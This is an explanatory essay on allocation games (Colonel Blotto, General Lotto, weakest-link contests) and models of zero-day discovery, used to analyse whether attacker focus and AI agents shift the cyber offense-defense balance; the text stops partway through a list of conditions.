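# Attacker Focus, Defender Coverage and AI: Allocation Games and the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance

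## Terms and the basic allocation game

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war first used the idea for armies and borders, and writers on computer security have since borrowed it to ask whether hackers or defenders have the easier job. A common argument that hackers have it easier is that they can focus on one target. Suppose a company has 300 computer systems, including a customer website, a payroll database, mail servers, many laptops and a few forgotten old machines. The security team has to protect all of them on one budget, while an attacker can pick a single system and spend everything there. Whether this gives the attacker a large advantage, and one that grows with every system the company adds, depends on what the two sides want and what they can spend. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this problem since 1921.

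### Vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The definition in the glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers security procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones has a vulnerability too. An exploit is a tool, usually software, that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that removes the vulnerability or makes it less serious. Both definitions follow lecture notes from Brooklyn College, *Information Security*. A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. The same notes use "breach" for any attack, but in most security writing a breach is a successful attack, in which the intruder got in or got data out. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, so the defender has no time to prepare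 a fix.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Agents give attackers and defenders extra labor. An attacker can use them to look for flaws in a target's software and to work on many targets at once. A defender can use them to search the same software first, draft patches, and read through logs for signs of an intruder. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, predicted that progress in AI would in effect increase the number of software vulnerabilities each side can discover. In the games below, agents therefore enlarge each side's budget, possibly by different amounts.

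### Two measures of the balance

"Relative ease" is too loose to calculate with. Garfinkel and Dafoe start from three quantities: the attacker's investment A, the defender's investment D, and some measure S of how well the attack goes. They then suppose a function F that gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. If we knew F completely, we would know how spending turns into successful attacks. The offense-defense balance summarizes F in one number, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this.

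Older definitions used a simple ratio. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, gave the example of a state that must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, which makes the balance 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio holds at every scale, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. It also assumes that an attack either works or fails, and that the sums invested determine which. They argue that it is more natural to describe an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure with cyberattacks in terms of degrees of success and probabilities.

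Their own first measure keeps the ratio and repairs both faults. Choose a level of success, s, and find the smallest budget with which the attacker could expect to reach it, given what the defender is spending. Then divide:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

The ratio-for-success divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, so a larger number means an easier attack. Suppose the company spends $10 million a year on security, and an attacker with $2 million could expect to capture a tenth of the total value of its systems. The ratio-for-success at one tenth is then 5. If the company reorganizes its defenses, at no extra cost, so that an attacker would need $5 million to expect the same share, the ratio drops to 2.

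The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, runs the question in the opposite direction. Fix the ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's at some number r, and calculate how well the attacker does:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

With r at 5 and D at $10 million, the attacker in the example has $2 million and can expect a tenth of the value. The two measures come from the same function and usually move together. Both can also change as D grows with r fixed. A company that outspends its attackers five to one may be more or less safe with a budget of $10 million than with one of $100 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this scaling and built a model of the hunt for zero-days around it.

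Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so strictly speaking there is no single balance. They note that most historical writing about "the" balance is about European states trying to seize territory. In the example of the 300-system company, a criminal gang after ransom money would be content with almost any of the systems, or with a different company altogether, and it measures success in money. A foreign intelligence service may want one engineer's files and nothing else. The software and the security team are the same in both cases, but S is a different quantity and F is a different function, so the company could be in a strong position against the spies and a weak one against the gang.

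The measured offense-defense balance also depends on the unit of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for money, capabilities (in a ground war, armored divisions) and the utility that each side gives up, and they do not think any one of these is always best. If AI agents make an hour of searching for flaws ten times cheaper for the attacker alone, the balance shifts toward offense when measured in dollars but stays the same when measured in hours of work.

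### Colonel Blotto

An allocation game is a game in which each side divides a limited budget among several targets. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the classic example in 1921 as a model of "the art of war or of economic and financial speculation" (quoted in Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*). It later became known as the Colonel Blotto game. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a 1950 research memorandum by Gross and Wagner for the US Air Force, describes Colonel Blotto and an enemy who must divide their forces among a set of hills at the same time, neither knowing how the other has divided theirs.

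Each player splits a fixed budget among the targets. The player who puts more into a target wins its whole value, and the other gets nothing. Each player tries to win as much total value as possible, which is called an additive objective. For a company, the targets are its systems, and the budget could be money, staff hours or the running time of AI agents.

Three targets are enough to show the main difficulty. Suppose the company has three systems of equal value, and the company and the attacker each have 12 units of effort. If the company puts 4 units on each system, an attacker who knows this can put 6 on each of two systems and take both. If the company instead puts 6 units on each of two systems and leaves the third unprotected, an attacker who knows this can put 7 on one of the protected systems and 5 on the unprotected one, and again take two.

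An attacker who knows how the defender has split its effort can beat any fixed split. The best-protected system always holds at least a third of the defender's effort, so the other two together hold at most two thirds. An attacker with an equal budget can ignore the strongest system and outbid the defender on the other two with effort to spare. Any budget over 8 units would be enough. Predictability would hurt the attacker in the same way. If the defender knew the attacker's habits, it could give up the system that the attacker hits hardest, outbid the attacker on the other two, and lose only one system out of three.

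Players can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which is a rule for choosing an allocation at random with set probabilities. The HET Website's profile *Émile Borel, 1871-1956* credits Borel with the concept, which game theory took up later. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a game like Blotto, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every equilibrium has the same expected payoff, and that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will get at least that payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare this guarantee to the worst-case bounds that engineers put on the effect of disturbances in a control system. The guarantee holds for a defender even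 if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the attacker cannot see which allocation was drawn.

For three targets and equal forces, Gross and Wagner gave a geometric recipe for such a strategy. Blotto draws a triangle whose sides are proportional to the values of the three hills, inscribes a circle in it and places a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a point uniformly at random on the hemisphere's curved surface and projects it straight down onto the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, and Blotto divides his force in proportion to their areas. When the hills have equal value, the share sent to each hill is uniformly distributed between zero and two thirds of his force, and the three shares always add up to his total force.

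When the company divides its 12 units using this recipe, each system gets a random amount between 0 and 8. An attacker who sends 4 units to a system now wins it half the time, one who sends 6 wins it three times in four, and one who sends 8 wins it practically every time. The attacker therefore wins one and a half systems on average with 4-4-4, 6-6-0 or 8-4-0. Only very concentrated plans do worse. Sending all 12 units to a single system wins that system for certain, but no others. The defender could count on keeping only one system with a fixed plan, but now keeps one and a half on average.

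Concentration can still be the right choice in Blotto when one target is worth much more than the others. If one hill is worth more than the other two together, the three values cannot form the sides of a triangle, and Gross and Wagner's solution with equal forces is for both players to send everything to the most valuable hill.

### From Borel to General Lotto

The game is very hard to solve in general. The first solution covered three equal battlefields and equal forces. Most histories, including *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025), date it to a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville, but Paarporn and Marden date it to the 1921 note. Gross and Wagner extended it to any number of equal battlefields, still with equal forces. They solved the game with unequal forces only for two battlefields, and nobody got much further for more than fifty years.

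The amounts are hard to randomize because they must add up to a fixed budget. A player with 12 units cannot draw a random amount for each target separately, because the total could be 9 one day and 15 the next. The draws must depend on one another so that the total stays fixed while the amount for each target still follows the right probability distribution. In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson worked out how to do this for two players with unequal budgets and any number of equally valuable battlefields. He used results on auctions in which every bidder pays, and copulas, which join separate probability distributions into one. Paarporn and Marden describe much applied work that followed, some of it in cybersecurity. According to Dziubiński, the solution for a middle range of budgets is still unknown when effort comes in indivisible units, such as whole analysts.

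Most recent work avoids the obstacle by relaxing the rule that causes it. In a General Lotto game, a player's budget has to hold only on average, so the player may exceed it on one draw and fall below it on another. Hart (2008) introduced the name, along with a version in whole numbers, in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*. In that version, a strategy is a probability distribution whose mean equals the player's average force per battlefield. Each player draws a number, and a player's payoff is the chance that their draw is higher minus the chance that it is lower. The economist Roger Myerson had defined the continuous version in 1993, without that name, while studying elections.

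The relaxation greatly simplifies the mathematics, because each target can have its own random draw and the draws need not add up to a fixed total. It also sacrifices little realism when there are many targets. Paarporn and Marden report that the General Lotto game accurately approximates the fixed-budget game when there are ten or more.

### What each side can expect

The General Lotto game with an additive objective has a very compact solution. Call the smaller budget X and the larger one Y, and let both sides agree on what each target is worth. In equilibrium the weaker side expects to win this share of the total value:

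X ÷ 2Y

The stronger side expects to win the rest. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, prove this as a special case of a broader theorem, and the strategies in their proof show where the formula comes from. For each target, the stronger side draws an amount at random between zero and twice the target's proportional share of its budget. The weaker side's budget is too small to do this for every target, so it allocates nothing to any given target with probability 1 − X/Y and otherwise draws from the same range as its opponent. When it does compete for a target, it wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning that target is half of X/Y, or X ÷ 2Y.

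Suppose the company has 100 systems worth $1 million each. If attacker and defender have equal budgets, X/Y is 1 and the attacker expects to win half the total, or $50 million. If the defender has twice the attacker's budget, the weaker side's share is 1 ÷ (2 × 2), or a quarter, so the attacker expects $25 million. If the attacker has twice the defender's budget, the defender expects to keep a quarter and the attacker expects $75 million. These results depend on the game's rule that whoever spends a little more on a system takes all of it, and they are not forecasts of what real companies lose.

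| Defender's budget ÷ attacker's budget | Attacker's expected share of total value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | 7/8 |

The table can be read from left to right to find the success a given budget ratio produces, or from right to left to find the ratio needed for a given level of success. Neither measure depends on the total amount of money involved. If AI agents made both sides ten times as productive, every line of the table would stay the same. If they made the attacker ten times as productive and the defender only five, the defender's relative budget would halve, and a company that used to lose a quarter of the value would now expect to lose half.

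The formula does not include the number of targets. A company that splits its 100 systems into 1,000 smaller ones, with the same total value and the same security budget, faces the same expected loss. If it adds systems that have value of their own, its expected loss in dollars rises because there is more to steal, but the attacker's share stays the same.

This seems to conflict with the intuition that focus helps the attacker. Against the stronger side's random defense, each unit of the weaker side's effort wins the same expected value on any target, up to that target's ceiling. An attacker therefore gains nothing by concentrating effort on one target, and wastes any effort above the ceiling. In the example with 100 equal systems and equal budgets, the ceiling on each system is 2% of the budget. An attacker who puts the whole budget into one system is sure to win it, but gets only 1% of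 the total value, compared with an average of 50% from spreading the effort.

In the game's solution, the poorer side is forced to focus. A player with a tenth of the opponent's budget contests on average one target in ten, chosen at random so that the opponent cannot prepare. This applies to attackers and defenders alike, so a security team outspent this heavily should leave most of its systems uncovered at any given moment and keep changing which ones.

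With strictly fixed budgets, the formula fails when the two sides are very unequal. For n equal targets, Kovenock and Roberson find that the weaker side does worse than X ÷ 2Y when its budget is less than 2/n of the stronger side's, because it has already narrowed its effort to as few targets as it can. Below 1/n, the stronger side can outbid it on every target at once. With 300 systems, those thresholds are 1/150 and 1/300, so they matter only when one side's budget is a tiny fraction of the other's, and they then hurt the side that is trying to concentrate. Schwartz and colleagues derive the same shares for fixed budgets when targets differ in value, provided there are at least three targets of each value, and more if the budgets are far apart.

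The additive objective is a much bigger assumption than any of these. In this game, the capture of one system out of 100 is a bad result for the attacker and a good one for the defender. Many security teams would not describe their job that way. If losing a single system means losing everything, the formula again depends on the number of targets.

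## The view that narrow focus favors the attacker

A defender has a weakest-link objective if it wins only when every target holds. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) traces the name to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who imagined an island ringed by dikes built by different people. Whether the island floods depends only on the lowest dike. The paper applies the idea to terrorism, because voters often judge a government by whether it stops every attack. One of its examples is the IRA, the armed group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland. In October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying but failed to kill her. It warned, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, that "we only have to be lucky once" and that Thatcher would have to be "lucky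 always".

People in computer security have said for decades that the attacker has to find only one vulnerability, while the security specialist needs countermeasures for all of them. Healey (2021) repeats this conventional wisdom in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*. Healey thinks that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole since its early days. But they often fail against particular defenders, so he prefers to ask under what conditions each side has the advantage.

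### The argument

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. One success is enough. An attacker that gets into a single system can take what it came for, or use that system to reach the rest.
2. The attacker chooses where to strike. It can study a company's systems and put its whole budget into the one that looks weakest.
3. The defender must cover everything. It doesn't know which system the attacker will pick, so it has to divide its budget among all of them.
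4. AI makes choosing cheap. Agents can examine thousands of systems for weaknesses in the time a human attacker would need for a few.

If all four are true, a small attacker can beat a much richer defender, every system the defender adds makes its position worse, and AI increases the attacker's advantage.

*Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a detailed recent version of this view. It describes the attacker's task as search and the defender's as coverage. The attacker picks a small subset of a company's systems and looks for one it can break into. The defender has to protect all of them, including old applications the business won't give up and services it meant to shut down years ago. The paper defines "coverage density" as the defender's total resources divided by the number of things it has to defend. Most organizations add systems faster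 than they add security staff, so their coverage density falls. Prioritizing the most important systems helps, but an attacker can still get in through a neglected system that connects to something valuable.

The alliance's claim about AI depends on the difference between targeted and mass attacks. In a targeted attack, skilled people spend weeks or months studying one organization. In a mass attack, they send the same email or try the same exploit against thousands of organizations and know almost nothing about any of them. The alliance argues that AI lets attackers run mass attacks with close to the quality of targeted ones, and that it lets people with little skill run competent campaigns. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems, but they gain little until they install the fixes.

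The alliance calls its model conceptual and compares it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy from terms that mostly can't be measured. It multiplies a tenfold gain in choosing targets by a fivefold gain in exploiting them to get a fiftyfold gain, but all three numbers are illustrative. It is also inconsistent about premise 4, because it puts the cost of selecting a target at "essentially zero" but then describes selection in targeted attacks as taking a lot of time and expertise. Zero better describes where AI may be pushing this cost than what it has been so far. The alliance doesn't expect the attacker's advantage to last, because developers with AI should find more and more flaws before they release their software.

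### Anderson's lone bug hunter

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives a numerical example of the contrast between search and coverage. Anderson imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find, on average. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

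With a million bugs to find, testers come across one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one in a year. Brian's 10 million hours of testing yield about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so he has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 and 10% because of an arithmetic slip. Brian would need ten years to reach 10%, and by then Paddy would have found about ten bugs. The chance that Brian knew of all ten would be below one in a billion.

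The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's point. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100. Anderson concluded that "attack is simply easier than defense" and compared computer networks to the Wild West, where lawmen had to defend every place outlaws might strike.

He considered three possible solutions. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers to find a useful one each year, but Brian would still find only 1% of the useful ones. Second, one change might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might if half of them were the same kind of memory error. Third, engineers might make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers who write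 applications for their platforms. The second and third solutions would leave fewer bugs to find, which would help Brian more than any realistic increase in testing hours.

The example depends on testers finding bugs at random and independently of one another. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, Brian will probably have found the ones that Paddy finds. The number of bugs is also finite, so a testing program hundreds of times larger than Brian's would start to run out of bugs to find.

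### The weakest-link game

The General Lotto game, in which budgets hold only on average, can test the argument more generally. Call the attacker's budget A, the defender's budget D and the number of targets n. As before, whoever puts more on a target wins it, with ties going to the defender. The defender now wins the game only if it holds every target, and the attacker wins if it takes at least one. The result depends on a single number, the relative attacker strength:

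α = nA ÷ D

α is the attacker's whole budget divided by D/n, the defender's average budget per target. The Cloud Security Alliance calls D/n coverage density.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, state the known solution before extending it. In equilibrium, the defender's chance of holding everything is:

1 − α/2 when α is at most 1

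1/(2α) when α is greater than 1

The formula follows from the two sides' strategies. The defender draws one level of effort at random and applies it to every target. The attacker picks one target at random and attacks only that one.

The first case is α below 1, where the defender is the stronger side. The defender picks a protection level uniformly at random between 0 and 2D/n and applies it to every target, so it uses D/n per target on average and meets its budget. An attacker that puts an amount y on one target, up to that ceiling, wins with probability y ÷ (2D/n). Its attacks average A, so its overall chance of success is at most A ÷ (2D/n), which is α/2. Spreading the attack over several targets doesn't help, because they all have the same protection and the smaller efforts fail whenever the largest one does. The defender can therefore guarantee itself at least a 1 − α/2 chance of winning.

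The attacker can also make sure that the defender does no better than this. The attacker does nothing with probability 1 − α. Otherwise it picks a target at random and draws an amount from the same range as the defender, 0 to 2D/n, so its average spending, including the times it does nothing, is A. The defender can't tell where the attack will fall, so a unit of defense is worth the same on any target, up to 2D/n. However the defender divides its budget, it stops at most half of the attacks, so the attacker succeeds with probability at least α/2.

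When α is above 1, the attacker is the stronger side and attacks every time, putting an amount between 0 and 2A on one random target. The defender commits nothing with probability 1 − 1/α, and otherwise draws one level between 0 and 2A and puts that much on every target. It wins half the time when it defends, so its overall chance of winning is 1/(2α).

In the additive game, too, the poorer side competes only some of the time and wins half of the contests it enters. The two games are identical when there is one target, but with n targets the weakest-link objective has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's budget by n. An attacker with $1 million and ten targets to choose from does as well as one with $10 million and a single target.

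Here is what the two objectives give for ten targets of equal value:

| Defender's budget ÷ attacker's budget | α | Chance that all ten targets hold | Share of value the defender keeps under an additive objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 95% | 99.5% |

A defender with ten times the attacker's budget loses only a twentieth of the value in one game but half of all contests in the other. The company with 300 systems needs 300 times the attacker's budget for an even chance of holding all of them, and 3,000 times for a 95% chance.

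### What changes the odds

Cheap AI labor helps the attacker in this game only if it multiplies the attacker's budget by more than the defender's. If it multiplied both budgets by the same number, α would stay the same and nothing would change, as in the additive game. If it multiplied the attacker's budget by twice as much as the defender's, α would double, and a defender with an even chance would drop to 25%.

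Adding targets hurts the defender even when AI changes nothing. Going from 10 targets to 20 on the same budgets also doubles α and cuts the defender's chance from 50% to 25%. Retiring five of the original 10 instead raises it to 75%. To keep the same odds as targets are added, the defender has to increase its budget in proportion to their number, and the Cloud Security Alliance complains that most companies don't.

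Under an additive objective, splitting the same value among more targets made no difference. The attacker was just as free to concentrate in that game but gained nothing by it. The two games differ only in what counts as winning, so the attacker's advantage must come from the win condition. The attacker exploits that condition by focusing, because when one capture is enough to win, any resources used on a second target are wasted.

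Reversing the win condition gives the defender the advantage. Suppose the attacker wants to destroy a company's data, and the company keeps ten copies, any one of which is enough to restore everything. The attacker has to destroy every copy, so the defender needs to save only one and concentrates its budget accordingly. With equal budgets, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time.

Premise 2, that the attacker chooses where to strike, matters little in the equilibrium. The defender protects every target equally, so no target is a better choice than another and the attacker chooses at random. In this game, the attacker can't see how the defender has allocated resources before choosing a target. Arce and colleagues defend that assumption on the grounds that real defenders can usually hide their resources or move them faster than an attacker can respond.

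AI reconnaissance could weaken this defense. If the attacker could see the exact level of protection before each attack, the defender would gain nothing from varying it and could do no better than to keep D/n on every target all the time. The attacker would then need only slightly more than D/n to win. When α is below 1, it could commit that much in almost a fraction α of contests, so its chance of success would nearly double, from α/2 to almost α. For a defender with ten targets and 100 times the attacker's budget, the chance of success would fall from 95% to about 90%. With ten times the budget, it would fall from 50% to almost nothing. Premise 4 therefore has some force if easier target selection means that the attacker can see which defenses are up when it strikes.

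A different objection to Premise 3 is that some defenses protect many things at once. A login system that asks for a second proof of identity covers every application behind it. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn model a defender who has resources of this kind and faces several types of attack, any one of which can compromise the system. In one of their cases, the attacker has 3 units for the first type of attack and 1 unit for the second. The defender has a specialist resource that works only against the first type, and a generalist one that works against both, at 80% effectiveness against the first. With 2 units of the specialist resource and 4 of the generalist, their formula gives the defender a 38% chance of winning. If the generalist resource could stop only the second type of attack, the chance would be 29%. The defender must still stop every type of attack, but no longer needs separate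 protection against each one.

### Fixed budgets and empty defenses

The weakest-link results are more sensitive to the Lotto game's loose budgets than the additive results are. If both budgets are strictly fixed and the attacker has A, a defender with at least n times as much can put A on every target. The attacker can never exceed A anywhere, so the defender never loses. In the Lotto game, a defender with exactly n times the attacker's budget has only a 50% chance of winning, because the attacker's budget only has to average A and it can sometimes spend nearly 2A.

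Having many targets doesn't remove this discrepancy. Under an additive objective, a bit too much on one target tends to offset a bit too little on another, but this can't happen when the whole attack falls on one target. Which game is more realistic depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that can wait, save money and come back next month is closer to the Lotto game. A group with one chance and a set amount to spend is closer to the fixed-budget game, where the defender's position can be much safer.

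Even with fixed budgets, an attacker has the advantage over a defender whose budget is no larger than its own. With ten targets and equal budgets, the attacker can choose one target at random and spend its whole budget there. The defender can match that spending on only one target, and only by leaving the other nine undefended, so it stops the attack at most one time in ten.

The defender's equilibrium strategy in the Lotto game is also hard to take literally. With equal budgets and ten targets, α is 10, so the defender protects nothing 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it covers all ten targets and spends, on average, ten times its normal budget. No sensible company would switch off its security nine days out of ten, partly because much of what it buys, such as an installed patch, keeps working the next day.

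The strategy makes sense in the game because thin protection everywhere is useless. If the defender always spread its budget evenly, each target would get a tenth of what the attacker has, and the attacker would win every time. Making no effort on most days and defending properly on a few raises the defender's chance of winning from zero to 5%. That figure fairly reflects how weak the defender's position is, but the schedule that produces it depends on the assumptions that the slightly larger effort always wins and that effort doesn't carry over between contests.

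### When attacks can fail by luck

Economists have also studied weakest-link contests in which neither side has a set budget. Each side puts a value on winning and chooses how much to spend, which it loses whether or not it wins. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models such a contest with a noisy rule for each target, under which a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort there. A defender that puts 5 units on a target against the attacker's 1 unit has a 5/6 chance of holding it. If it does the same on four targets, the chance that all four hold is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%.

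In Clark and Konrad's equilibrium, the attacker hits every target with equal force. Under the noisy rule, the first unit of effort on a target raises the chance of success more than another unit on a target already under attack, so the attacker does better by spreading its effort. But with enough targets, the defender's expected payoff is still zero, even if it has an advantage at each one. That is, the cost of defending cancels out what the defender expects to save. In some of these cases, the defender sometimes gives up without spending anything.

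Even a small number of targets can reduce the defender's expected payoff to zero. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) presents the solution, in which the defender expects a positive payoff only if it values winning more than n − 1 times as highly as the attacker does. A defender that values its network at five times what the attacker would gain from breaking it therefore expects no positive payoff once there are six targets. In Clark and Konrad's model, extra targets hurt the defender even though the attacker never focuses, which is further evidence that the win condition causes the harm.

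*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) kept effort costly but went back to the rule that the larger effort always wins. In every equilibrium, an attacker facing a weakest-link network again strikes at most one target, and the defender protects either all of them or none. The attacker's and defender's values replace the two budgets in α, which otherwise works as before. When the defender values its network at more than n times what the attacker would gain, the attacker sometimes doesn't attack. With four targets, a defender's value of 200 and an attacker's value of 40, this happens one time in five.

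Kovenock and Roberson also allow for systems that mix weakest links with backups. Each weakest-link target adds 1 to the defender's exposure. A group that fails only if every target in it falls adds 1 divided by the number of targets in the group. In their illustration, three weakest-link pairs and two groups of five backups have 16 targets in total but an exposure of only 6.4. A count of everything a company owns can therefore be much larger than the n that belongs in the formula.

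### Laboratory experiments

Kovenock and colleagues tested both rules on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each pair of players had four targets. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned 40 tokens, or 80 in a second version, for taking at least one. Both lost whatever they spent. In each version the students played 20 rounds, against a new opponent each time, and switched between attack and defense halfway through. The researchers paid them according to their results in four randomly chosen rounds.

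When the larger effort always won, the students behaved much as the theory predicts. Attackers attacked at most one target 89% of the time when the prize was 40 tokens, and 81% of the time when it was 80. For the larger prize, the theory predicts that the defender covers all four targets 62.5% of the time and none otherwise. The students covered all four 62% of the time and none 30% of the time. With values in place of budgets, the formula for α predicts that the attacker wins 40% of the time for the small prize and 69% for the large one. The student attackers won 33% and 68% of the time.

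Under the noisy rule, attackers should in theory attack all four targets. They did so only 24% of the time with the small prize and 32% with the large one. In more than half of the rounds (54% and 51%), they attacked one target or none. Defenders were closer to the theory in the number of targets they covered, protecting all four in 92% and 84% of rounds, but they varied the amounts far more than they would in equilibrium. The researchers suggest that people find it natural to put everything on one target when one success is enough, whether or not that is the best plan. The same habit could explain why attackers did so well against the theoretical benchmark under the first rule, where it is the correct strategy.

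It is less clear how much attacking only one target reduced the students' earnings. Kovenock and colleagues matched the students' attack plans against randomly chosen defenses from the same treatment. When they excluded attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount, single-target plans earned an average of 3.8 tokens with the small prize, compared with 6.7 for plans that attacked all four targets. With the large prize, the averages were 23.4 and 29.5. When they included the overspenders, many of whom had attacked all four targets, the averages were almost equal, at 2.8 and 3.1 with the small prize and 23.1 and 22.8 with the large one.

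## The view that enough investment favors the defender

In the games described so far, multiplying both budgets by ten changed nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many real conflicts, growth in both sides' investment first helps the attacker and later the defender, even if the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a country that builds a wall along its border. An invader can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border open, partly because of cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

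Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. AI agents could produce it by increasing both sides' budgets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they distinguish new kinds of weapon from larger quantities of existing ones. A tool that finds software flaws faster fits mostly in the second category. They concede that AI's greatest impact might come from an unforeseen new kind of weapon, which their model would not cover.

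### The zero-day model

The model calculates how many zero-days an attacker can expect to collect in some period. The defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker puts effort A into looking for them, and the defender puts in D. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, until there are none left. Each side finds a random selection, independently of the other. A flaw becomes a zero-day if only the attacker finds it, because the defender fixes the flaws it finds. "The defender" here means everyone with an interest in fixing the software, including its maker and all its customers, so D can be much larger than any one company's budget.

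The expected number of zero-days is then:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Because the two searches are independent, this share is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker has found.

With ten flaws, the model gives these results:

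| Defender's effort | Expected zero-days, equal effort | Chance of at least one, equal effort | Expected zero-days, attacker at triple effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 97.8% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When each side spends 1 unit of effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. The number peaks at 2.5 when each side spends 5 units, falls back to 0.9 at 9, and reaches zero at 10. At low effort, the two sides seldom find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this is the normal situation, and that bug hunting by defenders therefore does little to reduce attackers' supply of zero-days. His conclusion holds in the model as long as the defender has found only a small share of the flaws.

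An attacker who always spends three times as much as the defender does far better at first. Its expected number of zero-days peaks at about 6.7, when the defender spends 3⅓ units and the attacker has found all ten flaws. After that, extra effort gains the attacker nothing and each further unit of defense removes one zero-day, so the attacker still ends up with none when the defender spends 10 units.

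The ratio-for-success also rises and then falls. When the defender spends 5 units, an attacker needs only 2 to expect one zero-day, a ratio of 2.5. When the defender spends 9, the attacker needs 10, a ratio of 0.9. If the defender spends more than 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough to expect one zero-day.

### When one zero-day is enough

Under a weakest-link objective, the attacker cares more about the chance of having at least one zero-day than about the average number. The percentages in the table were calculated from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and are not their own results. The calculation assumes that each side finds exactly as many flaws as it has units of effort.

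With equal effort, the attacker has no zero-day only if both sides have found exactly the same flaws. At 5 units each, there are 252 possible sets of five flaws out of ten, so the attacker has at least one zero-day 99.6% of the time. At 9 units each, both sides have missed one flaw, and the attacker still has a 90% chance of a zero-day because they probably missed different ones. That chance falls to zero when the defender uses a tenth unit and finds the last flaw. With three times the defender's effort, the attacker knows of more flaws than the defender, and so is certain to have a zero-day, until the defender has found all ten.

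The drop is even steeper in software with more flaws. If there are 1,000 and each side has found 999, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of knowing the one the defender missed.

A defender who searches much harder than its attackers doesn't have to be this thorough. When there are many flaws and the defender has found a share c of them, the chance that it knows all k of the flaws an attacker has found is about c^k. If the defender has found 90% of the flaws, an attacker who has found one flaw has a 10% chance of holding a zero-day, and an attacker who has found ten has a 65% chance. To reduce the second attacker's chance to 10%, the defender would need to find 99% of the flaws. Anderson's example of Brian and Paddy is the same calculation with c at 1%. For a company, k is the total number of flaws found by everyone who might attack it, which could be large even if each attacker finds only a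 few.

### The four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the zero-day model as a special case of a more general one, in which the attack surface consists of separate points that each side can cover to some degree. They list four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- Local defense superiority: if the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
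- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, there is likely to be at least one point where the attacker has much more coverage than the defender and can achieve something.
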